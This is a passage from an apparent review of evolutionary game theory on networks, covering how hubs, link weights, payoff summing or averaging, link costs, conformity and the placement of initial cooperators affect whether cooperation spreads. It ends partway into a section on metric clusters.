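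McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, extended the approach to any starting arrangement of invaders. Under strong selection, exact analysis is feasible only on special structures such as stars, according to Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*. In their simulations on a grid of 10,000 agents, one strategy soon took over under weak selection, much as it would by chance. With selection ten times as strong, cooperators and defectors settled into a lasting, fluctuating mixture, which a fixation probability does not describe. Even with weak selection, the largest population for which Wang and colleagues found published exact thresholds had about 5,000 agents, whereas a laptop can simulate 160,000.

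### Several cooperators in different arrangements

On a regular network of N individuals, n cooperators would take over with probability n/N wherever they stood if payoffs had no influence, but their arrangement matters once payoffs count. In *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) derived the critical b/c for any arrangement of cooperators under death-birth updating.

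If the cooperators stand at random positions, the threshold is the same for any number of them. A second cooperator next to the first lowers it, because the two help each other from the first round. Cooperators at least three steps apart raise it, because each pays the full cost and receives nothing. The Frucht graph, a network of 12 nodes with three links each, shows the size of the effect. The formula gives these thresholds:

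| Starting cooperators | Critical b/c |
|---|---|
| One | 5 |
| Two, adjacent and with no shared neighbour | 4.67 |
| Two, at least three steps apart | 5.4 |
| Three, all at least three steps apart | 6 |

Chen and colleagues also found more extreme cases. On one small network, a single cooperator had a threshold of 28, but no benefit was large enough for selection to favour a particular larger group. On another, selection could not favour any single cooperator, but a certain group had a threshold of 42.

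Under weak selection, three scattered cooperators on the Frucht graph take over about a quarter of the time and one cooperator about a twelfth of the time, whatever b/c is. The threshold determines only whether payoffs raise or lower that chance, so an arrangement with a higher threshold can still be more likely to succeed. As a regular network grows, the threshold approaches k for every arrangement, so careful placement within it helps mainly when the network is small.

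### Strong links and protected nodes

When links differ in strength, agents interact more often across strong links and are more likely to copy strategies across them. Allen and colleagues found that strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. On a large network where each agent has four links of equal strength, the threshold is 4. If one of the four is ten times as strong as the others, and the strong links join agents in pairs, the threshold falls to 1.64. As the strong link gets stronger, the threshold approaches 1, where any cooperation that creates a net benefit is favoured.

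Those results concern death-birth updating. Birth-death updating, in which agents pass their strategies to neighbours, is less favourable to cooperation. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) proved that, under weak selection, birth-death updating never favours cooperation on an isothermal network, where every node's occupant is replaced equally often. Helping a neighbour makes that neighbour more likely to reproduce, and its offspring may then replace the helper.

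Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, proved that unequal link strengths can overcome this obstacle. If a network has at least six nodes and a path that visits all of them, then for any b/c above 1 there are link strengths with which weak selection favours a single cooperator under birth-death updating and averaged payoffs.

The simplest case is a line of six nodes whose five links have strengths Q, q, 1, q and Q, with Q much larger than q and q much larger than 1. Suppose q = 100 and Q = 1,000,000. The third node sends 99% of its offspring to the second node and 1% across the weak central link to the fourth. The second node sends almost all its offspring to the first and only one in 10,000 back to the third. The third node therefore determines the strategies of the first and second, which hardly ever replace it. The fourth node does the same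 for the fifth and sixth. Chowdhury calls the two central nodes pins and the nodes that adopt their strategies followers.

A cooperator that starts on a follower's node almost always disappears. One that starts on a pin soon has two cooperating followers, and the two groups of three on the line then compete. Each cooperator earns about b − c and each defector about 0, so the cooperating pin reproduces more often and is more likely to convert the other pin across the central link. The converted pin's followers then switch too. Helping followers no longer endangers the cooperator, because followers rarely replace a pin. With these link strengths the threshold is about 1.06, and larger differences in strength bring it as close to 1 as desired.

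Each pin has a total link weight of 101, the lowest of any node, compared with about a million for each follower. If payoffs had no influence, a newcomer on a pin would take over almost half the time, and one on a follower's node about once in 20,000 attempts. This matches the earlier result for exporting, in which a newcomer's chance of taking over is inversely proportional to its degree.

A line must have at least six nodes because each pin needs two followers. A single follower could send its offspring only to the pin, so it would keep replacing the pin. On a line of five nodes, the threshold for a randomly placed cooperator is at least 7. On rings, the lower limit is smaller, at 3 for four nodes and 3/2 for five.

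For longer lines and other networks, Chowdhury's construction sets the link strengths along a path that visits every node once, then makes all other links very weak. The theorem shows that suitable strengths exist, but gives little information about networks whose links have similar strengths. It also does not cover stars with three or more leaves, because no path can visit every leaf without passing through the hub more than once.

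## A scale-free network that starts half cooperative

Under weak selection, a cooperator on a hub does well mostly because other agents copy hubs often, and its earnings matter little. Earnings matter much more in the simulations that made scale-free networks prominent in this field. In *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005), Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco summed each agent's payoff over all its links and used those sums to determine who copied whom, so a hub could earn many times as much as its neighbours. Cooperators did far better than on regular networks. Much of the later work examines how far that result depends on summing payoffs, on the links between hubs, and on starting with half of the population cooperating.

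### What Santos and Pacheco simulated

Santos and Pacheco put 10,000 agents on scale-free networks, including Barabási-Albert ones, and had them play the weak game with b above 1 for 10,000 rounds. All agents updated simultaneously with the replicator rule. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2006), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, repeated the runs with an average of four links per agent and confirmed that cooperation was much higher than on regular networks. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, found that cooperators dominate for every b between 1 and 2, whereas on regular networks they nearly die out above about 1.2.

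The advantage shrinks when agents have more links. In *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009), Li, Wu and colleagues ran the same model with eight links per agent, and only about 40% of agents cooperated at b = 2.

In a companion study, *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) tested a wider range of games. They fixed R at 1 and P at 0, and varied T up to 2 and S down to −1. They again started with cooperators on a random half of 10,000 nodes, and averaged each result over 100 runs, ten on each of ten networks. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators died out when everyone met everyone. They survived for some values of T and S on networks whose degrees varied only mildly, for more values on scale-free networks with random wiring, and for the most on Barabási-Albert networks.

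Santos and colleagues produced the random wiring by swapping the ends of links in finished Barabási-Albert networks, which leaves every agent's degree unchanged. The lower cooperation must therefore come from the pattern of links. The swapping mainly removes the tendency of the oldest and largest hubs to be neighbours.

Their results held for populations from 100 to 100,000, though they were noisier at 100. They also found that a low S hurts cooperators more than a high T does. The weak game sets S to zero, so it leaves out the more damaging part of the dilemma and tests scale-free networks under the conditions where they do best.

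### Two hubs, step by step

Hubs favour cooperation because their neighbours copy them, which raises a cooperating hub's payoff and lowers a defecting hub's. Suppose two linked hubs each have ten leaves of their own, and b = 1.5. One hub cooperates, the other defects, and five of each hub's leaves cooperate.

The defecting hub earns 1.5 from each of its five cooperating leaves and 1.5 from the other hub, for a total of 9. The cooperating hub earns 1 from each of its five cooperating leaves and nothing from the defecting hub, for a total of 5, so defection is ahead at this point.

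A leaf can copy only its hub. Under the replicator rule, it does so with probability equal to the payoff gap divided by 16.5, which is b times the hub's 11 links. The defecting hub earns 9 and its cooperating leaves earn nothing, so each of them switches to defection with probability 9/16.5, or 55%. Each switch lowers the hub's payoff by 1.5 per round. The cooperating hub earns 5 and its defecting leaves earn 1.5 each, so each of them switches to cooperation with probability 3.5/16.5, or 21%. Each switch raises the hub's payoff by 1 per round. After one round, the defecting hub has on average 2.3 cooperating leaves and earns about 4.9, while the cooperating hub has on average 6.1 cooperating leaves and earns about 6.1.

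| | Cooperating hub earns | Defecting hub earns | Chance per round that one hub copies the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: half of all leaves cooperate | 5 | 9 | 2.2%, cooperator copies defector |
| After every leaf has copied its hub | 10 | 1.5 | 4.7%, defector copies cooperator |

Cooperation could be lost in the first round or two, while the defecting hub earns more and the cooperating hub may copy it. The cooperating hub picks the other hub with probability 1/11 and then switches with probability 4/16.5, which gives the 2.2%. With the small risk from later rounds included, cooperation disappears in about one run in forty. If agents always copied their best-earning neighbour instead, the cooperating hub would switch at once, and everyone would be defecting after two rounds.

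Once every leaf has copied its hub, the defecting hub copies the cooperating one after about 21 rounds on average. Its ten leaves still defect, and each earns 1.5 by exploiting it, while the hub earns only 1, from the other hub. The leaves have no better-earning neighbour to copy, and the hub may copy one of them and defect again. If the hub had two cooperating neighbours, it would earn 2 and its leaves would start to copy it. A large hub on a Barabási-Albert network often has several other hubs as neighbours, so a converted hub can have the cooperating neighbours it needs.

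Whole networks show the same sequence. Tomassini and colleagues saw cooperation fall at the beginning of every run and then usually climb again, sometimes very late. In a run by Szolnoki and colleagues with b = 1.5, the last defecting hub switched to cooperation after around 16,000 steps, with each agent getting an average of one chance to update per step. The share of cooperators then rose sharply because the hub's followers switched too.

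The copying rule also matters. When agents copied their best-earning neighbour and all updated at once, cooperation never recovered in about a fifth of the 40 runs that Tomassini and colleagues plotted for b = 1.8. Updating agents one at a time raised cooperation under this rule and made it steadier. If a defecting hub has only cooperating neighbours and they all copy it at once, they all become defectors in one round. If they update one at a time, the first few to switch lower the hub's income, so later neighbours have less reason to copy it.

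### Same start, opposite endings

Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, asked whether the number of cooperators tends to rise or fall at each possible share of cooperators. They ran 20 million simulations from every possible starting share, on networks of 1,000 agents with four links on average, using summed payoffs and the Fermi rule. On regular networks, the population moved towards a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. Barabási-Albert networks had a tipping point, above which cooperation tended to spread to nearly everyone and below which it tended to die out.

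The tipping point exists because cooperators gain an advantage only after capturing hubs, which is difficult for isolated cooperators. The share of cooperators needed falls during a run as they cluster, so cooperators can start below the threshold and still succeed if enough of them survive until it has dropped. Even half the population is not always enough. Pinheiro and colleagues show two runs that both started with 50% cooperators in a game equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 5. One ended with everyone cooperating and the other with everyone defecting.

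An established cooperative population can lose cooperation when a few of its hubs defect. Tomassini and colleagues let populations settle, switched between one and five cooperating hubs to defection, and continued each run for 6,000 more rounds. With the replicator rule and summed payoffs, about one run in six did not return to its earlier level of cooperation. Switching a few randomly chosen agents had no effect, since nearly all of them had few links.

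Starting with half the agents cooperating also makes it very likely that some hubs cooperate from the beginning. If the cooperators are placed at random, the chance that the ten best-connected agents are all defectors is 1 in 1,024. If only 1% of agents cooperate, that chance is about 90%. As late as 2014, *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* noted that little was known about how cooperators invade such networks.

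### Links between hubs

If hubs influence each other through their links, separating them should weaken cooperation. Li and colleagues tested this on a network model in which nodes age and stop receiving links. The network has the same power-law exponent of 3 as a Barabási-Albert network, but its nodes form a long chain of tight clusters. The shortest path between two nodes that each have at least 50 links passes through more than 100 other nodes on average, compared with slightly more than one in the Barabási-Albert network.

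Everyone cooperated on both networks up to b = 1.4. At higher values of b, cooperation fell quickly on the chain-like network. At b = 2, when agents had four links on average, cooperation was half as common there as on the Barabási-Albert network. When they had eight, it vanished from the chain-like network.

A node placed between the two hubs of the earlier example shows why. Suppose all the defecting hub's leaves already defect. If the middle node cooperates, it earns 1 from the cooperating hub, while the defecting hub earns 1.5 from it, so it may copy the defecting hub. Once it defects, it earns 1.5 from the cooperating hub, but that hub earns far more, so the middle node soon copies it and cooperates again. The middle node keeps switching, and the defecting hub never has a cooperating neighbour that earns more than it does.

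Li and colleagues simulated both arrangements 1,000 times with b = 1.5 and 50 leaves per hub. In both, cooperation in the defecting star fell almost to zero. It then recovered completely when the hubs shared a link, but did not recover when ten nodes lay between them. They also let leaves copy one another at random with probability 0.1, which avoids the problem of a converted hub whose leaves all defect.

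But more links between hubs do not always increase cooperation. Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, rewired Barabási-Albert networks of 1,024 agents without changing any agent's degree. They scored each network from 0 to 1 by how strongly its high-degree agents link to one another. Cooperation peaked at scores of about 0.35 to 0.45. At T = 1.31, most hubs defected in the highest-scoring networks.

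Nath and colleagues attribute this to direct contact between defecting and cooperating hubs. In the first round of the two-star example, the cooperating hub faced a 2.2% risk from its one link to a defecting hub. A hub with several defecting hubs as neighbours faces this risk from each of them, and each cooperating hub lost makes the next loss more likely. Links between hubs spread whichever strategy earns more at the time, which early in a run is often defection.

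### Networks that grow while agents play

In all of these simulations the network was fully built before the first round. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperative scale-free networks despite the presence of defector hubs*, let the network grow during play. Ten newcomers joined between rounds, each a cooperator or defector with equal probability, and linked preferentially to the agents that had earned the most. This produced a scale-free network of 4,000 agents playing the weak game.

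While the network grew, the hubs defected. New cooperators kept joining for them to exploit, which made up for the neighbours who had turned to defection. On a fixed network, defecting ruins a hub because it soon has nobody left to exploit.

After growth stopped, cooperators took over most of the low-degree nodes within 10,000 steps, but some hubs were still defecting after ten million. Hubs almost never kept defecting this long at low b, but they did so more often as b rose. Overall cooperation was still high. When Poncela and colleagues took one network grown with b = 2.1 and used it as a fixed network for other values of b, it supported more cooperation than a Barabási-Albert network.

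Randomly reassigning strategies among the agents left cooperation high, but rewiring the links while keeping every agent's degree the same reduced it to below the Barabási-Albert level. The wiring was therefore responsible for the high cooperation. In the original networks, defecting hubs were linked mainly to low-degree agents, many of which were also linked to cooperating hubs. Those agents switched back and forth between the two strategies, so the defecting hubs kept some income. Cooperating hubs were also linked to one another and to many steady cooperators.

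Li and colleagues and Poncela and colleagues both found defecting hubs that survive because no cooperating hub is next to them. On the chain-like network, a defecting hub has a whole region to itself, whereas on the grown network it competes with cooperating hubs for the same low-degree neighbours. We therefore cannot reliably predict how the rest of the population behaves from a defecting hub alone.

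### Averaging the payoffs

The main objection to the hub mechanism is that it depends on summing payoffs, because hubs earn so much by playing so many games. If payoffs are averaged instead, the cooperating hub in the two-star example earns 5/11, or 0.45, in the first round, while each of its defecting leaves still earns 1.5 and has no reason to copy it. The hub picks a defecting leaf with probability 5/11 and then copies it with probability 70%. Including the small chance of copying the defecting hub, it gives up cooperation in the first round with probability 34%, compared with 2.2% when payoffs are summed.

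Szolnoki and colleagues gave each agent α times its summed payoff plus (1 − α) times its average payoff, and varied α continuously from 1 (pure summing) to 0 (pure averaging). Cooperation fell steadily as α decreased. At α = 0, cooperators practically died out for every b above 1.2, much as on a regular network. Tomassini and colleagues used a slightly different formula and found the same decline. According to Masuda's *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007), Santos and Pacheco reported in 2006 that averaging removes much of the benefit.

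The decline is steady, but the direction in which strategies spread changes abruptly. For any α above zero, they spread mainly from agents with many links to agents with few, and at α = 0 the direction reversed. Even a small weight on the summed payoff is enough to keep hubs ahead. Suppose a hub earns 80 from 100 links, an average of 0.8, and a defector earns 3 from two links. With α = 0.05, the hub's payoff is 4.76 and the defector's is 1.58, though the defector has the higher average.

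When α was close to zero and b was 1.5, cooperators still held most of the hubs, even though cooperation elsewhere had fallen. But the hubs switched strategy much more often. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that cooperators can still reach the hubs but cannot keep them permanently, so a cooperating hub no longer has time to build a stable following.

### A price for every link

Masuda kept summed payoffs but subtracted a participation cost h from each agent's payoff for every link in every round. In a regular network this changes nothing, because everyone loses the same total. On a scale-free network, hubs lose the most. With h = 0.5, the cooperating hub in the two-star example starts with 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, and each of its defecting leaves earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The leaves then have no reason to copy the hub, and the hub may copy them.

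Masuda simulated the weak game on Barabási-Albert networks of 5,000 agents, with an average of eight links each and half of the agents cooperating at the start. He compared these networks with regular random networks of the same size and average degree.

| Cost per link, where mutual cooperation pays 1 | Result on the scale-free network after 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| below about 0.24 | hubs earn more than others, and cooperation is much higher than on the regular network |
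| 0.3 | more cooperation than on the regular network only up to T = 1.4 |
| 0.6 | more cooperation only up to T = 1.1 |
| 1 | no advantage left |
| 2 or more | about half still cooperate, whatever T is |

The 50% in the last row is the starting share of cooperators, not evidence that cooperation succeeds. When each link reduces an agent's payoff this much, agents with few links lose least, so they keep the strategy they started with, in some runs for more than 300,000 rounds. Masuda expects the share to fall eventually.

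At T = 1.5, agents with more links earned more when h was below 0.24 and less when it was above. The direction of influence reversed at the same value of h, and hubs began to switch strategy more often than agents with few links. The results were similar for the donation game.

A participation cost is equivalent to subtracting a constant from every entry in the payoff table, and Tomassini and colleagues tested such shifts directly. Subtracting 1 from every payoff, equivalent to h = 1, reduced cooperation. Adding 5 made the outcome unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and mass defection in others. Such a large bonus protects defecting hubs. A defecting hub with 20 links to defectors would earn 100, more than the 72 that a cooperating hub earns from 12 links to cooperators. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the largest hubs happen to be cooperators or defectors.

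The same group later proposed a correction in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*. It measures payoffs relative to the amount a player can guarantee itself in each game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is P. Adding a constant to every payoff then has no effect, and hubs can still earn more than other agents. With this correction, cooperation still emerged in the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks. But the correction does not answer Masuda's objection, because a fee on every link lowers the guaranteed amount by the same fee, and subtracting that amount cancels the fee.

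### When more contacts bring more earnings

Summing payoffs fits the many settings in which, as Vilone and colleagues argue, more interactions bring more income. A trader with a hundred customers usually earns more than one with three. Santos and colleagues treat the summed payoff as an agent's fitness because individuals take part in different numbers of interactions. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* adds that people with many contacts must have managed to make and keep them, perhaps through better social skills or more opportunities. Averaging payoffs, by contrast, leaves hubs extremely vulnerable to defecting neighbours that have only one link.

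Masuda's contrasting examples are environmental problems, political conflicts and some personal relationships. People cannot always opt out of these, and even the best available outcome may be bad. A person with more such relationships is worse off.

The choice between the two rules depends on how much of the payoff from a contact goes into maintaining it. As a rough guide, hubs in Masuda's model keep their full advantage if maintaining a link uses up less than about a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation over it. Many business and professional contacts plausibly meet that condition, but time-consuming ones may not. Simulations can't show which kind is more common.

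Tomassini and colleagues also point out that agents in these models start on a finished network that happens to favour cooperation, and that preferential attachment lets the hubs form at no cost. If links were expensive, one would expect fewer large hubs. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that with averaged payoffs, cooperation did not evolve on fixed networks but did when agents could change their links as well as their strategies.

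### When agents also follow the majority

All of these models assume that agents consider only earnings, and laboratory experiments can test whether people do. Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, added conformity, the tendency to do what most of one's neighbours do. Their agents played a public goods game, a group version of the dilemma. Each cooperator pays 1 into a common pool, the pool grows by a factor of r, and all members share it equally whether or not they paid.

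Each agent gave some weight to earnings and the rest to conformity. It picked a random neighbour and was more likely to copy that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour earned more, or if more of its own neighbours used that strategy. An agent could therefore copy a neighbour that earned less. The simulations had 1,000 agents with an average of four links each, and half of the agents cooperated at the start.

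Conformity helped cooperation on a ring-shaped regular network, because it eliminated isolated defectors that had been earning well among cooperators, but it harmed cooperation on the scale-free network. Without conformity, cooperators on the scale-free network took over completely when r was 4 or more. When the weights on earnings and conformity varied evenly across agents, cooperation was much lower than without conformity at r = 3 and matched it only at r = 5. When most agents were strongly conformist, around half of the runs with r of 3 or more ended in full cooperation and the rest in full defection, and raising r made little difference.

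Manfredi and colleagues attribute the harm to the hubs. A hub that compares only earnings hardly ever copies a neighbour with few links, but a hub that also conforms can follow a majority of such neighbours. In the two-star example, half of the agents in the cooperating hub's neighbourhood, counting the hub itself, defect at the start. If the hub gives equal weight to earnings and conformity, its chance of switching to defection in the first round rises from 2.2% to about 15%. The defecting hub is now almost as likely to switch to cooperation, although it earns more than all its neighbours. With an even start, cooperation and defection therefore become about equally likely to win.

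Peña and colleagues had already found in 2009 that conformity can also hinder cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks. According to the review by Manfredi and colleagues, making agents with more links less inclined to conform can counteract this. So can dividing payoffs by degree, the same adjustment that removes the hubs' advantage when agents look only at earnings.

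## A population of defectors seeded at hubs or at many low-degree nodes

When half of the agents start as cooperators, some hubs almost certainly cooperate by chance. A small minority may not include any hubs, so its prospects depend on where its members start. Several researchers therefore chose the first cooperators' positions and compared a few cooperators on hubs with many on ordinary nodes. These cooperators can switch to defection, unlike the committed agents in other models.

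### Holding the best-connected half

In *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chen, Fu and Wang (2007) put 3,000 agents on Barabási-Albert networks with an average of four links per agent. The agents played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, summed their payoffs and copied random neighbours under the Fermi rule. Defectors initially made up anywhere from a small share to nearly all of the population, and they started in one of three places in the network.

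| Defectors start on | Outcome after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| the nodes with the fewest links | cooperation stays high for almost any b, even when few agents cooperate at the start |
| random nodes | cooperators usually dominate, but outcomes swing widely when nearly everyone defects at the start and b is high |
| the nodes with the most links | cooperators survive only at low b, and die out at every b once defectors start with more than half of the nodes |

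The cooperators' starting positions mattered more than their number. When they made up 45% of the population but all started on low-degree nodes, they always disappeared, while a much smaller group starting on the hubs could convert most of the network.

The 50% limit follows from how the network grows. Each new node brings two links, and in a large network half of the nodes never receive another. Two such nodes cannot be neighbours, because one would have had to receive a link from the other. Cooperators placed only on these nodes therefore have only defecting neighbours, so each cooperator earns nothing while each of its neighbours earns at least b. With b = 1.1 and Chen and colleagues' copying rule, such a cooperator switches to defection in the first round with a probability above 99.9%. If each new node brought four links instead, only a third of the nodes would never receive another,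 so the 50% figure is specific to sparse networks.

The same growth process favours cooperators on hubs because it links the hubs to one another, so the cooperators start as a cluster. Hubs are mostly the oldest nodes, and every node's first links go to older ones. In a network of 3,000 nodes, the oldest 30 (1%) have 57 links among themselves, so each is linked to almost four of the others on average. Thirty randomly chosen nodes would have an average of 0.6 links among them in total, so cooperators placed at random mostly start isolated from one another.

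The initial share of cooperators seems to matter less when they start at random positions. In Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues' *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, that share barely affected the number of nodes that settled into permanent cooperation, though it did affect the set of permanently defecting nodes.

### Seeding one degree at a time

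In a stricter test, Vilone and colleagues made every agent with a chosen number of links, k₀, start as a cooperator and all the others start as defectors. Raising k₀ gives each invader more links but reduces the number of invaders. Most networks had 1,000 agents, and each result is an average over 2,000 runs. The agents summed their payoffs and copied their best-earning neighbour.

| Network | Final share of cooperators as k₀ rises |
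|---|---|
| Scale-free, exponent 1.6 (very unequal degrees) | falls to almost nothing, then climbs to a large part of the population |
| Scale-free, exponent 2.7 | falls, climbs to a peak, then falls towards zero because hardly any nodes have so many links |
| Scale-free, exponent 5.6 (nearly equal degrees) | always low, and falls quickly |
| Random network, 3.5 links on average | always low, and falls quickly |

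The left arm of the U-shaped curve at exponent 1.6 mostly reflects how many cooperators there were at the start, so it does not show that many weakly connected invaders work nearly as well as a few strongly connected ones. On a network of 1,000 agents with between 2 and 31 links each, about 307 have two links and only 4 have 30. A run seeded at two links thus starts with about 31% cooperators, and their number then falls. Cooperators ended above their initial share only when k₀ exceeded a certain value, and only on networks with an exponent below 3.

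Vilone and colleagues then removed the trade-off by fixing the number of invaders and varying only their degree, on networks of 4,000 agents with exponent 1.6. Every run ended with either all agents cooperating or none. The chance of a cooperative takeover rose steeply with the invaders' degree, close to a fourth-power line that the researchers plotted alongside their results. On that line, doubling the degree makes a takeover sixteen times as likely. When payoffs don't influence copying, doubling an invader's degree only doubles its chance, so most of the hubs' advantage here came from their payoffs.

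The fixed-number runs probably overstate the advantage at the highest degrees. To place five invaders on nodes with a rare degree, for example, the researchers had to discard every network with fewer than five such nodes. The remaining networks have unusually many large hubs, which are more likely than usual to be neighbours.

### Why a few isolated hubs fail

A single cooperator cannot spread in these runs, even from the largest hub. It earns nothing from its defecting neighbours, while each of them earns at least T = 1.4 by exploiting it. So its neighbours don't copy it, and it switches to defection the next time it updates.

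A cooperating hub with two cooperating neighbours earns 2. If defectors earn P = 0.05 from each other, a defector with two links, one of them to this hub, earns 1.4 from the hub and 0.05 from its other neighbour. It then copies the hub, whose payoff rises to 3. The hub's two original cooperating neighbours earn only 1 each, but they keep cooperating because the hub is their best-earning neighbour. Three cooperators in a row can therefore start an invasion. The hub needs more cooperating neighbours when it is linked to a defector with many links. A defector with 30 links, one of them to a cooperator, earns 1.4 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.85, so the hub needs three cooperating neighbours to earn more.

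The question is how often seeded agents have seeded neighbours. On a randomly wired network, the chance that a given link leads to an agent with k₀ links is k₀P(k₀)/⟨k⟩, where P(k₀) is the share of agents with that degree and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree. The factor k₀ appears because an agent with more links is easier to reach by following one. A seeded agent has k₀ links, so its expected number of seeded neighbours is

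k₀²P(k₀)/⟨k⟩.

On a scale-free network with exponent β, P(k₀) is proportional to k₀ to the power −β, so the expected number is proportional to k₀ to the power 2 − β. A tenfold higher degree multiplies it by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, when β = 1.6. When β = 2.7 the factor is 10^−0.7, or about 0.2. For a network of 1,000 agents with between 2 and 31 links each, the formula gives these values:

| Degree | Agents, exponent 1.6 | Seeded neighbours each | Agents, exponent 2.7 | Seeded neighbours each |
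|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 | 0.22 | 189 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.36 | 7 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

Even in the best case, a seeded hub has on average fewer than the two cooperating neighbours it needs. Success therefore depends on chance links between several seeded hubs, which fits the finding that fixed-number runs end in either takeover or extinction. At exponent 2.7, a typical network of this size has no agent with exactly 30 links, and if one exists, it will probably have no seeded neighbour. On the random network, the expected number of seeded neighbours falls exponentially at high degrees, so highly connected invaders are hardly ever linked to each other.

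At exponent 1.6, the formula's value rises with degree throughout, so it explains the rising part of the U-shaped curve but not the initial fall. Vilone and colleagues attribute that fall to the network's limited size.

### One degree class or the whole top

The two studies seem to disagree about hubs. Chen and colleagues found that a small group of cooperating hubs is enough on a Barabási-Albert network, which has a degree exponent of 3. But Vilone and colleagues found that seeding the highest-degree nodes already fails at an exponent of 2.7.

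The difference lies in which hubs cooperate. Vilone and colleagues seeded only agents with exactly k₀ links, so a hub with 30 links could cooperate while hubs with 29 and 31 links defected. Chen and colleagues seeded every agent above a certain rank, so all of a seeded hub's neighbours above the cut-off also cooperate. If β is above 2, agents with at least k links hold a share of all link ends proportional to k to the power 2 − β. An agent at a cut-off of k links therefore has a number of seeded neighbours proportional to k to the power 3 − β.

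When every agent above a cut-off is seeded and the exponent is 2.7, raising the cut-off tenfold doubles the expected number of seeded neighbours, whereas raising the degree tenfold cut it to a fifth when only a single degree was seeded. At exponent 3, the number does not change with the cut-off. In a randomly wired network with the same degrees as Chen and colleagues' networks, an agent just above the cut-off has about three seeded neighbours, whether the cut-off is 10 links or 50. That is enough for a cluster, which is why a smaller group remains viable if it consists of the agents with the most links, but not otherwise.

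Both studies support the conclusion that highly connected invaders succeed if they are also connected to one another. This is hard to arrange, because a planner who could identify only a few scattered hubs would reproduce Vilone and colleagues' failures.

### Conversions run from hubs to their neighbours

Vilone and colleagues also recorded which agent each switching agent copied. On a network of 2,000 agents with exponent 1.6, seeded at nodes with 30 links, the agent copied one with more links than itself in 98% of the switches from defection to cooperation. With the replicator rule, the figure was 69%.

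Some of this bias would occur even if payoffs had no influence, because an agent's neighbours have, on average, more links than it does. In this network they had 1.59 times as many. But the agents that others copied had about 7 times as many links as their copiers under the first rule, and 5.8 times as many under the second.

When payoffs are summed, defection also spreads downwards from hubs, so we can infer little from the direction about cooperation in particular. When Vilone and colleagues divided each payoff by the agent's degree, cooperators survived only if they started on nodes with very few links. Their final share fell exponentially with k₀, and the few conversions that occurred mostly went the other way, from lower to higher degree.

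The third rule tested was moody conditional cooperation, which other researchers had derived from experiments with people. An agent that cooperated in the last round is more likely to do so again if more of its neighbours cooperated, and an agent that defected cooperates with a fixed probability. Agents copy these tendencies from their best-earning neighbour instead of copying a single move. About 85% of the conversions still went from higher-degree to lower-degree nodes, yet the final level of cooperation did not depend on where the first cooperators started. Defectors under this rule sometimes cooperate even without a cooperating neighbour, so cooperation can begin without a seed. Hubs can therefore spread their strategies to other nodes even when seeding cooperators at hubs does not raise the final level of cooperation.

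Vilone and colleagues suggest that a vaccination campaign in a sceptical population should concentrate on a few well-connected people instead of persuading as many people as possible. Their simulations support this only if having many contacts makes a person more successful, others can see and copy that success, and the chosen people know one another.

### Cooperators that arise by chance

In both placement experiments, the researchers put the cooperators on the hubs. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* tested whether cooperators reach the hubs without being placed there. All 5,000 agents defected at the start, and in each generation about 25 randomly chosen agents switched strategy. The networks had the degrees of Barabási-Albert networks but were wired at random.

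Cooperation did spread in the weak game, mostly within the first 300 to 400 generations, and much more with summed payoffs than with averaged ones. Two results differ from those of runs that start at half:

- With summed payoffs, more links per agent reduced cooperation. A new cooperator with many links faces more defectors before it finds a cooperating neighbour.
- With averaged payoffs, more links per agent increased cooperation, because rare cooperators were more likely to be linked to each other. The gap between the two payoff rules therefore narrowed.

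Where a successful invasion could start also depended on the payoff rule. With averaged payoffs, only low-degree agents could change the strategy of agents with more links. With summed payoffs, agents of widely varying degree could convert their neighbours, but hubs rarely changed strategy. Newcomers placed at random would mostly start on low-degree nodes and then have to spread to higher-degree ones, a step that placing them on hubs avoids.

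The most serious limitation of these results is that they come from the weak game. The same study repeated its simulations with the donation game, setting the cost to c = b − 1. Cooperation dropped sharply and held up only near b = 1.1, where the benefit to the partner is 11 times the cost. At b = 1.5, where the benefit is three times the cost, scale-free networks no longer had an advantage.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a lone cooperator on a hub with 30 links earns −30, whereas a defector there would earn zero. The cooperator needs more than ten cooperating neighbours to earn a positive amount. Summing payoffs over links increases a hub's losses as well as its gains, so seeded hubs must be much more tightly connected to one another than the three-in-a-row example suggests.

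### Many ordinary nodes in one neighbourhood

Invaders can make up for low degree with numbers if they occupy one part of the network. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (Kleineberg, 2017) compared three ways to place cooperators on half of the nodes: scattered at random, concentrated on hubs by choosing nodes with probability proportional to degree, or gathered in a "metric cluster".

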